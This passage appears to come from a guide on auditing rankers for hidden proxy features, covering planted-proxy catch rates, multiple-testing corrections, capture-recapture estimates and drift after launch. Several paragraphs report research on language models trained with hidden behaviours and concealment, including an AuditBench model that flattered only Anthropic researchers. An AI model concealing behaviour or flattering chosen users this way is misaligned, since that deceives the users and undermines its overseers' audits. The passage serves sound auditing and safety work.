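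*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied faults that nobody planted. The paper's agent looks for unexpected answers to real users' prompts, then edits the prompts to find out why. In one case, the model Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30. Gemma had relied on the inputs' names instead of the arithmetic, just as a ranker can rely on a spurious proxy feature.

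The researchers then asked another AI agent to predict whether a given edit would change a model's behaviour. Sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders all failed to improve its predictions. The tools' output usually included both the feature and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them. The agent wasn't allowed to make the edit and observe the result, but a developer could. Such an investigation costs about $1 to $2, so for a ranker, making the edits looks more useful than using the internal tools.

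### Red teams for search and recommendation

Nobody appears to have published a blind hunt for a planted proxy in a search engine or recommender, so there is no success rate to report. The chatbot figures are a poor substitute because the best tools in AuditBench depend on getting a model to write text, while many rankers only return scores. An ensemble of decision trees also has no internal activations for a sparse autoencoder to analyse. But a ranker usually hasn't been trained to hide anything, and a developer can score thousands of edited inputs with little compute.

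Generating varied inputs should carry over better to recommenders. One AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely noticed this in ordinary conversation. But when a tool had the model generate many different users, some said they worked at Anthropic, and with that clue the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on models with the weaker concealment training. A recommender could likewise rely on a proxy for only one group of users, and an auditor who tries a few typical accounts would miss it.

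*The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) lists simulated users, played by either a person or a program, as a red-teaming method. Researchers already use simulated users to evaluate recommenders, but for other purposes. *CoSimRec* (2026) measures how far coordinated content spreads through a recommender's feedback loop. Like *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), it studies effects chosen in advance rather than conducting an open-ended search for unknown faults.

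*SimUSER* (2025) uses language models to play users with detailed personas. It needs plenty of past activity to build each persona, so it works less well for new users. The paper also warns that language models may underrepresent some groups, which could lead designers to overlook those groups' needs. A red team that relied on such personas could miss a proxy that harms those groups. Because the personas come from logged activity, they may also reproduce the selections of the earlier ranker that determined what users saw.

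## How can a developer estimate what an audit missed?

A developer can estimate what an audit missed by hiding some known proxies and counting how many the auditors find. Mills proposed this method for software in 1972, as Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) recount in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*. Testers search a program that contains both planted and natural bugs, and the share of planted bugs they find serves as an estimate of the share of natural bugs they find.

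Suppose auditors find 12 of 20 planted proxies, a catch rate of 60%, and also find 6 proxies that nobody planted. If they catch unplanted proxies at the same rate, the ranker has about 6/0.6 = 10 of them, so the audit missed about 4.

### Planting the proxies

The developer trains many copies of the ranker, plants proxies in most and leaves the rest clean. The planted proxies should vary in kind. For an applicant ranker, they might include a single column such as university, a combination such as campus and timetable, the length of the cover letter, and a proxy that matters for only one type of job. Changing the training data is more realistic than changing the finished formula, because the copy then learns the proxy from data, as it would learn a natural one. For example, the developer can relabel some successful graduates of one university as rejected and retrain the ranker.

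The number of proxies in each copy also matters. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested language models on code files containing different numbers of security flaws. In C files, Llama 3.3 70B found 94% of the flaws when each file had one, but only 46% when each had nine. If human or AI auditors also tend to stop after a few findings, tests on copies with one proxy each will overestimate the catch rate for a ranker that has several.

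Before the audit, the developer has to confirm that each copy relies on its planted proxy, because auditors can't catch a proxy that isn't in use. *How to train your model organism* ran this check after planting demographic shortcuts in models that answer medical questions, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. It tested each model on questions with the relevant trait and on matching questions without it. A model that gave the planted answer to both would have learned to favour that answer for everyone, which is a different fault. The developer should also set the pass mark in advance, as *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* did for its check of AuditBench models. One requirement was that the 95% interval for a model's lead over the ordinary model had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points.

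A developer can measure false alarms by auditing clean copies, which have no planted faults. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), an AI auditor reported a bias in favour of nuclear energy in about 25% of sessions, although nobody had planted one. But a fault reported in a clean copy isn't necessarily a false alarm, because the copy may have natural faults. The same is true of the AuditBench models that Sheshadri and colleagues built. A developer can reduce this problem by keeping the real features and generating artificial labels from a known formula, as Felekis and colleagues did with the KuaiRand data.

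The auditors shouldn't know which copies are clean or what kinds of proxy to expect, and the people who built the audit tools shouldn't choose the proxies. *EnvOS* (2026), which describes an auditing system for AI agents that use computers, reports tests with different degrees of this separation. In one, the researchers kept the design of the cases separate from the system's earlier results but still built the cases themselves. In another, a different AI model designed and built the cases. The researchers consider even this weaker than a check by an independent team.

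### How precise is the catch rate?

Twenty planted proxies give only a rough estimate. For an observed catch rate $\hat p$ among $n$ planted proxies, the Wilson 95% interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

For 12 out of 20, the interval for the detection rate runs from about 39% to 78%. Dividing the 6 natural proxies found in the example by those two rates gives a total of 8 to 15, so the audit could have missed 2 to 9. This range is too narrow because it ignores the role of chance in finding those 6.

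Even if the auditors catch all 20, they can conclude only that their true catch rate is above about 86%, with one-sided 95% confidence. If the true rate is $r$, the chance of catching all 20 is $r^{20}$, which falls to 5% when $r$ is 0.86. To support a rate above 95%, they would have to catch 59 out of 59.

These calculations treat the planted proxies as independent draws from the proxies that a real ranker might have. Twenty minor variations on four ideas provide much less information than twenty independent proxies. The choice of ideas can also change the result. In the medical study, an AI auditor recovered the race-based shortcut most often and the age-based one least often, so adding more race-based models would have raised the overall catch rate without improving the audit. A developer should report the rate for each kind of proxy as well as the total.

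Rare proxies are especially hard to rule out. If a proxy affects one list in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random lists has about a 90% chance of including none of the affected ones. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how much a clean result can change a reasonable person's belief about a model's safety. Kaur concluded that the eight test suites examined were adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Developers of a ranker can improve on random testing by sampling heavily from small groups of users or unusual jobs.

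### Are planted proxies easier to find?

Critics of Mills's method objected early on that planted bugs are much easier to find than natural ones. Bundt, Fasano and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) with eight fuzzers, programs that feed altered inputs to software until it crashes. In more than 80 years of computing time, the fuzzers found most of the planted bugs in many of the programs, including all 103 in one version of a file-identification tool. They found none of the 50 publicly reported natural bugs in the same collection of programs.

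This may be partly because the planted bugs tended to lie near code that runs on ordinary inputs. A ranker could have the same problem if planted proxies affect most lists while natural ones affect only a few.

For learned models, the best evidence comes from language models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models, each trained to have a particular behaviour or false belief. The study compared each model's internal activity on random web text with the original model's. The differences often revealed the subject of the extra training, even though the text was unrelated to it. An AI agent that could see these differences was more than twice as good as agents that could only talk to the models at identifying the training's general aim, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

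Szablewski and colleagues planted equally strong behaviours in models in several ways, then measured how often the output of activation oracles identified the behaviour. The average was 41.1% across models trained on the behaviour directly or as part of their ordinary training, and 10.8% for the ordinary-training models alone. The researchers also trained new models on the outputs of the first group, which passed on the behaviour without the original training data. The average for these new models was 16.3%.

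The two studies disagree about whether mixing unrelated data into the training is an effective remedy. *Narrow Finetuning* found that it removed most of the traces. When Szablewski and colleagues tried it with activation oracles, the success rate fell substantially in two of eight comparisons, rose substantially in two and barely changed in the other four.

These results mostly concern tools that look inside a model. Editing an applicant's university and scoring the application again doesn't depend on such traces, so the planting method should matter less once someone suspects the right feature. It could still affect whether anyone suspects it. A cautious developer should therefore treat the catch rate for planted proxies as optimistic. If the auditors in the example catch 30% of natural proxies, half their rate for planted ones, their 6 findings imply a total of 20, with 14 missed.

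A company can partly check this by giving the auditors old versions of its ranker in which it later discovered a natural proxy. These cases are realistic, but they include only proxies that somebody eventually found.

### When most of the flags are wrong

A high catch rate can produce a list made up mostly of false alarms. Suppose a ranker has 200 features and relies improperly on 5 of them, and a test has an 80% catch rate and a 10% false alarm rate:

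| | Proxies in use | Other features | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 5 | 195 | 200 |
| Flagged, on average | 4 | 19.5 | 23.5 |

Only about 4 of the roughly 23 flagged features (17%) are real proxies. Applying a second test with the same error rates to those features would leave 3.2 real proxies and about 2 false alarms, so most of the remaining flags would be right. This works only if the second test's errors are independent of the first's. Running the first test again on the same data would mostly repeat the same errors.

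Repeating an audit and accepting any finding that appears even once makes false alarms more likely. If each session has a 25% chance of producing a particular false report, five independent sessions have a 76% chance of producing it at least once. *Distill to Detect* instead measures the share of sessions that produce the same conclusion, which the developer can compare with the share for clean copies.

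Statistical tests have the same problem. With a threshold of 0.05, about 10 of the 195 other features would look significant by chance. With 200 tests, the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.00025, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. But this makes real proxies harder to detect. A test with an 80% chance of detecting a given proxy at the original threshold would have about a 19% chance at the new one. Restoring the 80% chance would take about 2.6 times as much data.

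A less strict method, which Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995, limits the expected share of flags that are false:

1. Sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest $k$ for which the $k$th p-value is at most $kq/m$, where $q$ is the share of false flags the developer will accept.
3. Flag the first $k$ features.

With 200 features and $q$ = 0.05, the limits are 0.00025, 0.0005, 0.00075, 0.001 and so on. If the four smallest p-values are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0007 and 0.0009, and no larger p-value is within its limit, the method flags all four. The Bonferroni correction would flag only the first. The guarantee holds for independent tests and some kinds of correlated tests, so a ranker with many overlapping features may need a stricter version.

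Neither correction helps if the test has too little data to detect an effect. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) recommends that, before an audit, developers choose the smallest effect worth detecting and calculate how much data they need to detect it. It also recommends reporting a null result from a smaller sample as underpowered.

### Methods that miss the same proxies

Using two methods helps only if the second catches something the first misses. Suppose each catches 60% of proxies. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If they miss exactly the same proxies, together they still miss 40%. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) describes the range between these cases. For two auditors who each miss a share $p$, with a correlation of $\rho$ between their misses, the share that both miss is

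$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

A correlation of 0.5 gives 28%. At that correlation, adding more auditors of the same kind has limited value, because any number of them provides no more information than two independent auditors would.

Methods that work very differently can still fail on the same cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the example of breast screening, where lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI. If a ranker stores the university twice, a test that masks one copy and a test that edits one copy can both miss the penalty.

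A developer can measure this overlap directly by planting proxies. Suppose that of 20 planted proxies, both methods catch 9, each catches 3 that the other misses, and neither catches the other 5. Each method catches 60%, and together they miss 25%. The developer would learn more from trying other methods on those 5 than from choosing the method with the highest overall score. Adding a method that catches only 30% of proxies would raise coverage from the first method's 60% to 90% if it caught only proxies that the first method missed.

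Two methods can also both find a fault without finding the same one. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten audit tools to ten leading language models. The tools all found that the models were biased, but their rankings of the models agreed no more than random orderings would. The developer therefore has to compare the specific proxies each method found.

### Estimating the total from the overlap

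In the real ranker, nobody can count the proxies that every team missed. Capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to estimate animal populations, tries to infer that number from the overlap between the teams' findings. If two teams find $n_1$ and $n_2$ proxies, with $m$ in common, the estimated total is

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

Suppose one team finds 8 proxies and another finds 6, with 4 in common. The first team found 4 of the second team's 6, or two thirds. If its 8 findings are also two thirds of all the proxies, there are 12 in total. The teams found 10 different proxies between them, so they would have missed 2. Chapman's formula, a common adjustment for small samples, gives a total of 11.6.

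The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every proxy is equally easy to find. If some are easier than others, both teams tend to find the easy ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Imagine a ranker with 8 obvious proxies, which each team has a 75% chance of finding, and 12 subtle ones, which each team has a one-in-six chance of finding. On average, each team finds 8 proxies, about 5 of which the other team also finds. The formula then gives a total of about 13, when the true number is 20.

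Some errors push the estimate up. If the two proxies that only the second team reported were false alarms, the correct estimate would be 8 × 4/4 = 8 instead of 12. Teams that divide the work, with one checking columns and the other checking text, will find few of the same proxies, which inflates the estimate. The estimate also depends on judgments about whether findings match, such as "formal tone" and "polished language". If only two of the four matches were correct, the estimate would double to 24.

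Briand and colleagues tested capture-recapture on NASA professionals' inspections of software requirements documents with known defects. The methods generally underestimated the number of defects, and none was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, the best approach was a jackknife estimator, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. Models of this type had a median error between 5% and 16%. In its simplest form, the jackknife takes the number of different defects found by $k$ inspectors and adds $(k-1)/k$ times the number that only one inspector found. If four teams find 10 different proxies, and 4 of those were each found by a single team, the estimate is 10 + 4 × 3/4 = 13. In a later review, Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues found that most evaluations recommended the jackknife, but they concluded that the field needed more experience of using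 such methods in practice.

The interval around an estimate may be narrow even when the estimate's assumptions are false. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used capture-recapture to estimate the number of AI agent actions from incomplete logs, in cases where the true number was known. In a live test, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs analysed. But in a simulation where the logs lost slightly more of the actions that one record couldn't capture, the interval contained the true number only 19% of the time and was barely wider than before. Auditors who tend to miss the same features could produce an equally precise and misleading estimate. A developer should use at least four teams, and treat the result as a rough minimum if the teams work independently and someone has removed the false alarms.

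### Proxies that arise after launch

All these methods estimate how many proxies exist at the time of the audit. New ones can appear later as the ranker's output changes its training data, the population changes, or people adapt to the ranker.

The first of these processes is feedback. In simulations by Merkov and colleagues at Criteo, a feature kept influencing the recommender through the click log after the team had removed it. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from people's searches, may be a real example of a related problem. In early 2013 its estimate was about double the official US figure. Lazer and colleagues argued in 2014 that Google's changes to its search engine, such as suggesting related searches, had probably increased the searches that the model treated as signs of flu. Flu Trends was a forecasting model rather than a ranker, and the feedback came from Google's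 search engine rather than from the forecasts.

A useful feature can become spurious when the population changes. Finlayson and colleagues reported in 2021 that the University of Michigan's hospital had switched off a sepsis alert in April 2020. The pandemic had changed the hospital's patients, which changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis in a way that no audit in 2019 could have measured.

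A proxy can also become less valid once people learn what a ranker rewards and have a reason to exploit it. In 2018 Facebook changed its news feed to give more weight to comments and reshares, as a proxy for meaningful interaction. According to internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* reported on in 2021, one Polish political party estimated that its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative because of the change.

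Shadow running can catch some of these problems early. The new ranker scores live requests, but users still see the old ranker's results. The developer can check whether the live population differs from the training data and which groups would move up or down. Because nobody sees the new ranker's results, shadow running can't reveal feedback or adaptation.

In a staged release, a small random share of users sees the new ranker, so the developer can measure their real responses. The new and old rankers should train on separate logs to avoid the distortion that Merkov and colleagues found when rankers shared a log. Showing a few items at random also helps because it produces data that neither ranker selected. But a small release may produce too little feedback to notice, and few people will change their behaviour for a ranker that reaches 1% of users.

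After the full launch, the developer can keep a small group of users on the old ranker. Comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation, because a political party that adapts its posts to the new ranker reaches users of both. To detect adaptation, the developer can regularly ask a panel of users to rate a random sample of items, and check whether features such as the number of comments still predict those ratings.
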